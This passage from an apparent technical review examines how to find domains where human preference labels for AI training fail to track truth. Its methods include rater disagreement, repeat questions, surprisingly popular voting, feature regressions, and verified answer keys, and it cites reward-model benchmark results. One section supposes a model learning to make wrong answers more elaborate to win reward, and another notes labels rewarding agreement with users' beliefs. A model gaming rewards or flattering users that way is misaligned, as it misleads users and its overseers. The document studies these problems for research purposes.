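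Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing people's demographic groups helps predict how they label comments. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They trained a model to predict whether each of 5,002 people would label a comment toxic, then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people randomly among the groups. The real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with the shuffled groups or a model without groups. For women, for example, the three scores were 62.3, 62.4 and 62.2 out of 100.

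That model had already learned from each person's own labels, about 22 per person before the researchers set some aside for testing. The experiment therefore shows that group membership added little to a record of someone's past choices, but it might still help predict the ratings of someone with no record. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 2,614 raters and five tasks, including the DICES safety ratings and the POPQUORN ratings of offensiveness and politeness. They gave a language model each rater's age, gender, race and education along with the text. This improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but made almost no difference for new people.

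The improvement for familiar raters came mainly from those with a unique combination of characteristics. The model had apparently learned to use the description to identify individual raters. An identification number worked much better, and adding the description to the number made no substantial difference.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion to the 2023 study, using the same source of toxicity ratings. Their model combined eight characteristics, including income, politics and the importance of religion. It scored 0.645 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.543 for the best model without such information. They argue that single characteristics are too crude, and that the 2023 design needed more labels per person than it had.

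Both criticisms are reasonable, but the new result doesn't show that the model could predict ratings from people who weren't in its training data. The researchers split the data by text, not by rater. Based on their figures, about two-thirds of the raters in the toxicity test set were also in the training set. Eight characteristics will often identify one person, so the model may again have used them to recognise individual raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from demographic information, mainly on datasets with a lot of disagreement, but 40% to 92% of the raters in its five datasets overlapped between the training and test sets.

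More personal information about raters may not help much either. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used comments Reddit users had written elsewhere to predict how they would judge who was at fault in a social dispute. With the five comments most similar to the dispute, the model was right 71.4% of the time. But about 70% of all verdicts cleared the person who had posted, so always guessing that verdict would have been nearly as accurate.

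### Many raters and many countries

Small differences between groups of raters matter more when developers combine ratings. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B would call a reply unsafe. Knowing a rater's group would barely help predict their answer. But a majority of 25 raters from group A would call the reply unsafe about 69% of the time, compared with 31% for group B. If the same percentages applied to choices between two answers, a reward model would learn a reward gap between them of +0.20 from group A's labels and −0.20 from group B's.

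Wang and colleagues explain the effect with a simple formula. If the personal part of each rating has variance σ², averaging n independent raters reduces that variance to σ²/n but leaves the group difference unchanged. In their experiments, demographic information hardly changed how well prompted language models predicted individual ratings (accuracy was 0.587 without it and at most 0.589 with it). It helped more with predicting average ratings, raising the correlation from 0.43 to as much as 0.54.

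Some of this gain may not come from what the models have learned about groups. A model given only the text will tend to predict the same answer for every rater, so its average prediction will be near the top or bottom of the scale. A model given different rater profiles produces a mixture of answers, and their average can distinguish mildly offensive texts from very offensive ones. Repeating the test with shuffled profiles would show how much of the gain remains.

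Developers could also balance raters by country, but few datasets record it. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets that report both raters' demographics and their countries. They sorted the countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which measures attitudes such as how traditional or secular people are. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after controlling for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 4.6% on average.

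Saakyan and colleagues also looked for texts that only one part of the world would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four broad groups and called a text culturally sensitive if there was more than a 50% probability that a majority in exactly one group would reject it. About 10% of texts in most of the datasets met this threshold, but only about 3% met a 70% threshold. One example was an angry comment about how long it would take the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up". All five raters from one of the more traditional groups found it offensive, while none of the eight from a more secular group did.

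The 10% figure probably includes some false alarms. If two groups of eight people were drawn from the same population, and each person had a 40% chance of calling a text unsafe, the groups would meet the 50% standard by chance about 21% of the time. Raters split less evenly on most texts, which would produce fewer false alarms, but a developer should still collect more ratings of a flagged text before concluding that cultures disagree about it.

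### When a difference means that someone is wrong

Pei and Jurgens asked people how offensive they thought each comment was, and two people who answer differently can both be right about their own reactions. If 70% of one group and 50% of another believe a factual claim, however, one group's error rate must be 20 points higher, whether the claim is true or false. The difference alone doesn't show which group is wrong more often.

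Safety ratings often combine values and facts. In DICES, one question asks whether a conversation contains theories that are "demonstrably false or outdated", and a "yes" counts towards the same overall verdict as a "yes" about bias. A gap between groups in that verdict could come from different standards or different knowledge. The dataset keeps the separate answers, so researchers could check the claims and measure how accurately each group spots misinformation. Knowledge can also affect ratings of offence, since a rater who has never heard of lynching would probably see nothing wrong with the chatbot's cheerful reply.

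There is little evidence on how demographics relate to accuracy in factual tasks, and the most direct evidence here comes from the reading questions in POPQUORN. Between them, 459 people answered 1,000 questions by highlighting the answer in a passage or indicating that it wasn't there. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school, and people in their forties and fifties mostly did better than the youngest group. There were also racial gaps, which Pei and Jurgens link to unequal schooling and economic opportunity, though their survey could not test the cause. The lack of a person term is less of a problem here because each person answered only ten questions. With the same correlation of 0.1, the difference for graduate degrees would still be significant.

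However, the score is an imperfect measure of accuracy because it depends on how closely the highlighted words match the answer key. If the key is "1912" and someone highlights "in April 1912", the score is 0.5, even though the answer is right. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 questions with imperfect scores and found that people had mostly located the answer but highlighted too much. In eight cases the key was wrong and the raters were right. Part of the education gap may therefore reflect how people highlight text. The test also doesn't measure subject knowledge, because people had the passage in front of them.

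Other evidence is even less direct. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that education was weakly associated with how often people labelled election posts as speculation or hate speech, but not with how often they labelled them as conspiracy theories. Without an answer key, these rates don't show who was more accurate. Political knowledge and general views about COVID-19 made little difference to accuracy in the studies of news articles and COVID-19 claims. General beliefs mattered a great deal in the experiment on unfamiliar technologies, partly because it was designed that way.

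Differences in how much groups care about truth probably don't explain the differences in accuracy. Before they used the models, most PRISM participants agreed that AI answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether answers should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average.

Hiring by education would be a crude way to get more accurate labels. Suppose graduates are right 64% of the time and other raters 58%, a gap as large as the one in the reading scores, and that accuracy within each group has a standard deviation of 10 points. A randomly chosen non-graduate would then be more accurate than a randomly chosen graduate about a third of the time. A short test on the subject would probably predict a rater's accuracy better than a degree would, and it wouldn't exclude capable people because of their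 background.

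## Finding weak domains from the labels alone

Testing raters on a subject requires questions with known answers, which take time to prepare. Developers usually have thousands of labels already, but these can indicate which subjects to distrust only indirectly, because a label that favors a false answer looks like any other. A method that uses only labels therefore has to assume something about how mistaken labels differ from sound ones. It might assume that raters who don't know a subject well disagree with each other or change their minds when asked again, that a few raters know better than the rest, or that some feature of the text misled the raters.

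### Disagreement between raters

The most obvious warning sign is disagreement among raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

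The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
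| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors, inventions or garbled text | 14% | 24% |

A developer who sent all the divided pairs to a fact-checker would therefore mostly pay to investigate differences in taste. The shares are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. They also don't measure how often raters make mistakes in general, because the sample included only divided pairs and so left out any pair where every rater preferred the same false answer.

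A split vote may also mean that both answers are good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers instead of choosing one, and for 79% of prompts at least two answers won majority approval. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend deciding, before collecting labels, what disagreement would mean. If people disagree about how often the name Susan occurs in a document, someone has miscounted, but labels that differ on whether a remark is sexist may accurately record different beliefs and experiences.

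Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict disagreement where a dataset has only one label per pair. Instead of a single score, one of these models gives each answer a mean μ, for how much raters like it on average, and a standard deviation σ, for how much their opinions vary. One rater's judgment of a pair is then a random draw from a normal distribution:

r(A) − r(B) ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B),

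where ρ allows for the tendency to judge similar answers alike. A draw between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, a draw from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a strong preference for A. Negative draws favour B in the same way. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label is close to the real one.

Suppose two answers have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two answers. An ordinary reward model would give a score difference of zero in both cases.

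Given one sharply divided pair and one on which raters agreed, this model picked out the divided pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would score 50%. A variant that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. Even the best of these results is weak. If the model's scores are normally distributed, only about 19% of the tenth of MultiPref pairs it ranks as most divisive would be sharply divided, compared with about 11% of all MultiPref pairs.

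Averaging over several answers to the same prompt seems more useful. Zhang and colleagues scored answers from five language models to each prompt in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts with the highest average scores. In 21 of them, the models differed over whether to comply, and 8 could reasonably be read in more than one way. These prompts are good candidates for a clearer policy or a clarifying question, but few seem to need an answer key.

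When raters disagree, they may not know the answer, or the question may have no settled answer, but disagreement alone doesn't show which. If four independent raters judge each pair and each is right 40% of the time, 84% of pairs get a split vote, so a mildly decoupled domain like this would stand out. But raters who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as raters who are nearly always right, so ranking domains by disagreement would place the worst domain level with one of the best.

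Efforts to raise agreement can make this problem worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who gave people very detailed definitions so that they would classify television violence consistently. The labelers agreed well with each other, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Asking the same rater again

People who have no opinion on a question often answer it anyway, and may answer differently next time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a label reflects a real preference by repeating the item, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or comparing the rater's answers to several items about the same issue.

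The researchers applied the idea to two existing datasets. In PRISM, some participants had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One rated a standard greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts on a 100-point scale. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers looked for prompts with the same meaning and found three pairs. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. This example is debatable because the reworded version refers to maximising power output, which may sound less hostile.

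The overall rate of inconsistency is hard to estimate. The paper reports that PRISM scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 near-identical cases, but in about 55% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check. The larger set probably includes different models' replies to the same prompt, which raters should often score differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the outcome of a vote. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of prompts they had rated. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. When five people voted, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

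That figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so a careful rater who separates mild requests from dangerous ones will look less consistent than someone who rates them all at 90. An appendix reports that 11 verdicts flipped when only the inconsistent half of the raters voted, compared with 17 when only the consistent half did. Some verdicts would presumably flip with any random half, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

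Inconsistency depended more on the subject than on the rater. In the study's statistical model, harm themes accounted for about half of the variation in inconsistency and individual raters for about a ninth. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of it. Part of the difference between themes may arise only because some contain a wider range of prompts. But if the pattern holds when raters judge exactly the same item twice, developers would gain more by looking for subjects where people's answers are unstable than by removing inconsistent raters.

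Asking raters the same question twice also helps explain a split vote. Suppose ten raters split five to five on a pair, and the developer asks them again a week later. About half will change their answers if they are guessing, but nearly all will repeat them if they hold firm views. Guessing points to ignorance, while firm disagreement suggests either a difference in values or a factual dispute in which one side is confidently wrong. The developer should usually be able to tell these last two apart by reading the pair.

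Rewording can also expose a preference for style, such as when raters reject a false claim in plain language but accept it in a confident tone. This test takes more work than a simple repeat, because someone has to check that the two versions make the same claim.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that simple repeats add 5–10% to the cost of labelling. In their example, a developer with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each spends another $250 to repeat 5% of them. Adding reworded versions raises the extra cost to 15–25%, and a full study with interviews and retests weeks later adds at least 50%. The cheapest version is enough to catch careless raters but probably not to compare subjects. If 500 repeats are split evenly across 20 subjects, each subject gets only 25, so a measured consistency of 80% would be uncertain by about 16 points in either direction.

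A consistent rater can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always applies an unusual meaning of "helpful". False beliefs can be just as stable. A person who is sure that the sun looks yellow from space will say so again next week, however the question is worded. Repeating a question detects guessing and passing moods, but a rater with a firmly held misconception passes this test more easily than one who is honestly unsure.

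### Asking raters to predict the vote

Condorcet's theorem implies that more votes make a misinformed majority harder to overturn. In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explains it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Each person answers yes or no and also predicts what share of the others will say yes. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

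Suppose 65% vote yes, but the average prediction was 75%. No gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule selects no. This is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

The 75% could be an average of two groups' predictions. People who think Philadelphia is the capital have no reason to expect much disagreement, so they predict that 80% will say yes. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that many people get this wrong, so they predict about 66%. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 66%, or about 75%. The informed minority predicts the 65% vote more accurately, and the majority's overestimate reveals that its answer is wrong.

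To apply the rule to preference labels, we would also have to ask raters which answer in each pair they expect most other raters to choose. A rater who notices that a polished answer is false might well expect others to miss the error. The experts who chose the opposite answer from the crowd on some MultiPref pairs could have been such a minority, if they were right and could predict the crowd's choice.

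Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule selects the correct answer as the number of voters grows without limit, but only under strong assumptions. Voters must report honestly, share the same background beliefs, and know how votes would be distributed if each answer were true. Those who vote for an answer must also think it more likely to be true than those who vote against it do.

Real groups of raters are also small. With 100 raters, the standard error of a 65% vote is about 5 points, so a 10-point gap between vote and prediction is just large enough to trust. With 20 raters, the standard error is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap itself. A developer who can't afford 100 raters for every pair could use them on a few dozen pairs in each subject and see how often the surprisingly popular answer differs from the majority's.

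The rule fails when no informed minority exists. If 95% of raters vote for a false answer and they predicted 93%, the rule selects that answer. The rule can also select a fringe belief that is more common than people realise. If 12% of raters accept a conspiracy theory and the average prediction was 8%, the theory is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. On matters of taste, a surprisingly popular answer shows only that raters misjudged one another's preferences. For example, the rule selects the stranger of two poems if 40% of raters like it better and they predicted 30%.

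Hosseini and colleagues extended the rule to rankings. The original version would require each person to predict how many people will choose each possible order, and even four items have 24 possible orders. The researchers instead asked only for the most common choice or a likely order, then compared the items two at a time. They recruited 720 crowdworkers to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Combining votes with predictions recovered the true order better than standard voting rules, even when votes and predictions were individually no better than guesses. However, the researchers had to convert the predictions into numbers, and they tuned the conversion on 15 questions with known answers.

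There is little evidence on preference labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested related rules with language models as the raters. It calculated the predictions from how often the models' answers matched across a whole dataset, instead of asking the models for them. In a simulation with four raters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

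They also proved that majority voting gives the true answer a larger average lead than the surprisingly popular rule does when every rater does at least as well as chance. That condition rules out decoupled domains, where the surprisingly popular rule should be most useful. The rule works with people because their predictions can reflect that a particular question fools most raters. Predictions calculated by averaging over thousands of questions lose that information.

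The same researchers devised an inverse rule, which subtracts the votes expected if the other models had answered differently. On pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, it matched the reference labels 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for majority voting. A language model also produced the reference labels, so these figures measure agreement between models more than accuracy.

Another of their methods estimates each model's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Agreement doesn't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, so the method relies on the assumption that they are better than chance. A domain where they are mostly wrong would therefore look like a good one. On exam questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, the weighting raised accuracy only from 17% to 25%.

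In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) trained models to predict, from an item's features, what share of other classifiers would agree with a given classifier about that item. They report better results than majority voting on ordinary classification tasks. Neither this study nor the one by Ai and colleagues involved human raters, so it remains untested whether people can foresee when others will be fooled by a false answer from an AI.

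### Features that the labels reward

In the misconception experiment, researchers wrote new answers to see whether raters preferred the truth. The same paper by Sharma and colleagues also examined labels that already existed. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the human labels:

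P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α measures how strongly the labels favor that feature when the other features stay the same.

On pairs held back for testing, the regression predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset reached about 72%. The 23 features therefore capture most of what a much larger model could predict, in a form people can read. Any one feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. People tended to prefer truthful answers, but they also tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs. Agreement was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest.

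Averages over a whole dataset can hide a domain where labels don't track truth. Suppose two answers are alike except that one is false and agrees with the user, while the other is true and does not. The log-odds that a labeler prefers the false answer are α(agreement) − α(truthfulness). The table uses invented coefficients for two subjects with equal numbers of labels.

| Subject | α for truthfulness | α for agreement | False answer wins |
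|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.30 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Diet | 0.10 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Both together | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |

A developer who fitted one regression to all the subjects together would conclude that truthfulness and agreement matter equally. Fitting a separate regression to each subject shows that labels on diet would favour the false answer. Sharma and colleagues did not report results by subject, but anyone with the labels could sort the prompts by subject and rerun the regression on each group.

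The main obstacle is the amount of data. If one pair in five differs on each of the two features, detecting a gap of 0.2 between their coefficients takes about 4,000 pairs per subject, so 15,000 pairs would cover fewer than four subjects. Sharma and colleagues also used a prior (a starting assumption) that pulls every coefficient strongly towards zero. With only a few hundred pairs, it would shrink nearly all the effects to almost zero, so a regression by subject would need a weaker prior.

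The regression also depends on GPT-4's judgments of which answer is more truthful. Random errors in these judgments would make truthfulness look less important than it is, especially in difficult subjects. Errors that GPT-4 shares with the raters are more dangerous. If GPT-4 repeats a diet myth that the raters believe, it will mark the false answer as more truthful, and the regression will show that the labels reward truth when they actually reward the myth.

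A fixed list of 23 features can also miss something that nobody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find features automatically, in three steps:

1. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe the difference between two answers using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
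2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate with its strength.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won about 14 percentage points less often. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers won about 8 points more often. In data from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, answers that refused the request won 31 points less often. A developer could use such results to decide where to look for wrong answers that won because they sounded certain. As with citations and length, though, these are correlations, and uncertain answers may lose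 for other reasons.

The first two steps don't use any labels, so a developer can run them before hiring raters. For example, if the two answers in every pair are equally confident, the developer can't learn from the labels whether raters reward confidence, and can generate more varied answers before collecting labels.

However, this method is poorly suited to finding factual errors directly. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. A false date and a true one can appear in nearly identical sentences. The method can show that raters reward certainty, but someone still has to check whether answers that sound certain are more often wrong.

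*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can reveal raters' biases. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) found that automatically discovered features predicted preferences about as well as expert-written ones. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2025) built the features into the reward model itself, so that a developer can see which ones raised a particular score.

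### Choosing a method

The best method depends partly on whether the developer can still collect more labels.

| Method | Data needed | Cost | What it can reveal | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Several labels per pair | One full label for each extra rater | Ignorance and unsettled questions | Errors that most raters share |
| Inconsistency | Repeated or reworded items | 5–25% more than ordinary labelling | Guessing, and choices that depend on wording | Firm false beliefs |
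| Predicted votes | A vote and a prediction from many raters per item | High for each item, so best for samples | Errors that an informed minority notices | Errors nobody notices, and underestimated fringe beliefs |
| Rewarded features | Thousands of existing labels per subject | Mainly computing | Preferences for style or agreement | Errors that don't show in the style, or that the LLM judge shares |

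If the dataset is finished and has one label per pair, the developer can only search for rewarded features unless they hire more raters. If labelling is still under way, repeating a few items costs little, and the developer can concentrate the repeats on subjects where the regression suggests that raters favour agreement or confidence over truth. Predictions are worth collecting where some raters probably know more than the rest, as in medicine, but less so for a new discovery that none of them has heard of.

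A common misconception can escape all four methods. If raters all believe it, give the same answer when asked again, and expect others to believe it too, the first three methods will not detect it. The regression will also miss it if the false answer is written in the same style as the true one and the LLM judge makes the same mistake.

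## Finding weak domains with verified answers and expert checks

Comparing labels with an answer key can expose even a misconception that every rater shares. Answer keys take time and money to build, so a developer has to decide how many verified items each subject needs. The response pairs also have to test what raters know, not just which style they like.

### A test for each domain

The basic procedure has four steps:

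1. Sort a sample of real prompts by subject and by how hard the answers are to check. A rater can look up the safe dose of a common painkiller in a minute but may need an hour for a rare drug interaction, so these belong in different groups although both are medical.
2. For each group, build pairs in which someone has established which answer is more accurate.
3. Slip these pairs into the ordinary work of the raters who will label the training data, with the usual instructions, pay and time limit. Raters who recognise a test may check more carefully than usual.
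4. Calculate label accuracy in each group, with its margin of error.

The number of pairs depends on how far the true accuracy p is from one half. For a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

At 60% accuracy this gives (0.98 + 0.41)²/0.01, or about 194.

| True label accuracy | Pairs per domain | Pairs for 20 domains |
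|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | about 780 | about 15,600 |
| 60% or 40% | 194 | about 3,900 |
| 70% or 30% | 47 | 940 |

These should be different pairs with one label each. Five raters judging 39 pairs also produce about 194 labels, but a pair that misleads one rater tends to mislead the others. If labels on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, those labels give only as much information as about 89 independent ones.

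Testing in two stages saves money. Suppose the developer first collects 50 labels in every domain and stops testing any domain where at least 33 are correct. A domain with 50% label accuracy would pass less than 2% of the time, while one with 80% accuracy would pass more than 99% of the time. If 14 of the 20 domains have 80% accuracy, only about six need the other 144 labels, and the total falls from about 3,900 labels to about 1,900.

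### Pooling small domains

A developer can also borrow information across domains. A multilevel model treats each domain's accuracy as a draw from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall average:

estimate = w × (accuracy in this domain) + (1 − w) × (average accuracy), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between domains, and s is the standard error of the domain's own accuracy estimate. If accuracy averages 70% and τ is 10 points, pooling improves precision as much as about 0.7 × 0.3/0.1² = 21 extra labels per domain would. If τ is only 5 points, the gain is equivalent to 84 extra labels, so 110 labels per domain would give the precision of 194, and 20 domains would need 2,200 labels.

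The saving from pooling depends on the domains being alike, which is doubtful for the ones a developer is looking for. Suppose a domain's true accuracy is 40%, and 20 of its 50 labels are correct. The pooled estimate is 49% with τ at 10 points, but 59% with τ at 5 points, which makes a decoupled domain look healthy. Pooling therefore saves most where it is most likely to hide a single bad domain. It is safer to pool only closely related subjects and investigate any domain whose unpooled figure is low.

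*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) used a model of this kind to compare language models' answers to questions about teaching, diet and caregiving. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.8 times as high for caregiving as for teaching, and the language models' relative strengths differed by domain. If the same is true of people, a developer can't assume that a rater's measured skill in one subject carries over to another.

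### Errors in the answer key

Benchmarks for reward models offer several ways to build verified pairs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used software to check whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, they took a majority vote of answers and then checked every item by hand. For factual questions, they told models to insert subtle errors into some answers, and kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. This last method takes little human labor, but the two models may share a misconception, and the researchers only spot-checked the results.

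Existing exams are another source of verified answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes PPE Correctness, a benchmark with 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 model answers marked right or wrong. A developer could draw many pairs from it, although exam questions may be unlike what users ask.

Answer keys written by experts can contain many errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark. A model's answers to 98 of them had been marked wrong, and the audit attributed 86 of those rejections to faults in the benchmark. It also found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory. Faulty keys can also distort comparisons between subjects. According to *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting faulty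 items in Humanity's Last Exam raised models' scores most in physics and in biology and medicine.

If the answer key is wrong in a share e of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to the raters', raters with true accuracy a will appear to have accuracy a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 10% of the key wrong, raters who are right 90% of the time appear to be right 82% of the time. With 43% wrong, as in the physics audit, they would appear to be right only 56% of the time, and a developer might discard accurate labels. If the key contains the same mistakes that the raters make, the labels look more accurate than they are.

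An answer key can also reflect popularity instead of accuracy. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mislabelled pairs in the chat portion of the original RewardBench, where the "better" answer was chosen mainly by which model usually won. In one pair, the prompt asked for the feelings of a climber on Everest, and the answer labelled better began by explaining that an AI has no emotions.

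### Matching the style of the answers

Even with a perfect answer key, measured accuracy depends on how the two answers are written. *RM-Bench* (2024) varies style and correctness separately. Each right and wrong answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). Combining every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The right answer is more elaborate in three pairs, the styles match in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three.

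The table gives results from one training run of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, before the researchers tried to correct its biases.

| Subject | Right answer more elaborate | Styles match | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.9% | 60.7% | 17.8% |
| Chat, with factual errors | 91.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Code | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.2% |
| Harmful requests | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
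| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.2% | 93.0% | 79.6% |

A developer could report that this model is right about mathematics 90% of the time or 18% of the time by changing only the style of the answers. Matched pairs come closest to measuring whether a judge can tell right from wrong, and the last column shows how far style can override that ability.

Neither figure alone predicts what training will reward, because that depends on the mix of pairs in the training data. Suppose the right answer is more elaborate in 30% of mathematics pairs, the styles match in 50%, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in 20%. Overall accuracy would be about 61%. A model might then learn to make its wrong answers more elaborate. If that shifted the shares to 10%, 40% and 50%, accuracy would fall to about 42%. A developer should therefore test matched and mismatched pairs separately, weight the results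 by how often each kind occurs, and repeat the calculation as the model changes.

A reward model made these choices, and people's choices may be less extreme. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) offers some evidence about people. When participants judged comments on ableist language sentence by sentence, they agreed with the AI's about as often as with the human's. When asked which set of comments they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the human's. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure, though it did not vary them independently.

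### Current results by subject

Reward models have become much better at judging correctness despite differences in style. When the RM-Bench team tested nearly 40 of them in 2024, leading models averaged 46.6% accuracy when style interfered, slightly worse than guessing. In newer results that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 93.5% on pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate, while the smallest scores 54.8%.

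On RewardBench 2, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "focus" questions test whether it can spot answers that stray from the request. Malik and colleagues published these results in 2025, and current models would probably do better.

| Judge | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
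| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% |

The ranking of the judges changes with the subject. Of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on mathematics and worst on facts, so an average score is a poor guide to which judge to trust in each domain.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Guessing scores 50%. The last column shows the results when the judge also saw a reference answer.

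| Legal task | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.3% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| Understanding documents | 64.9% | 81.4% | 90.1% |
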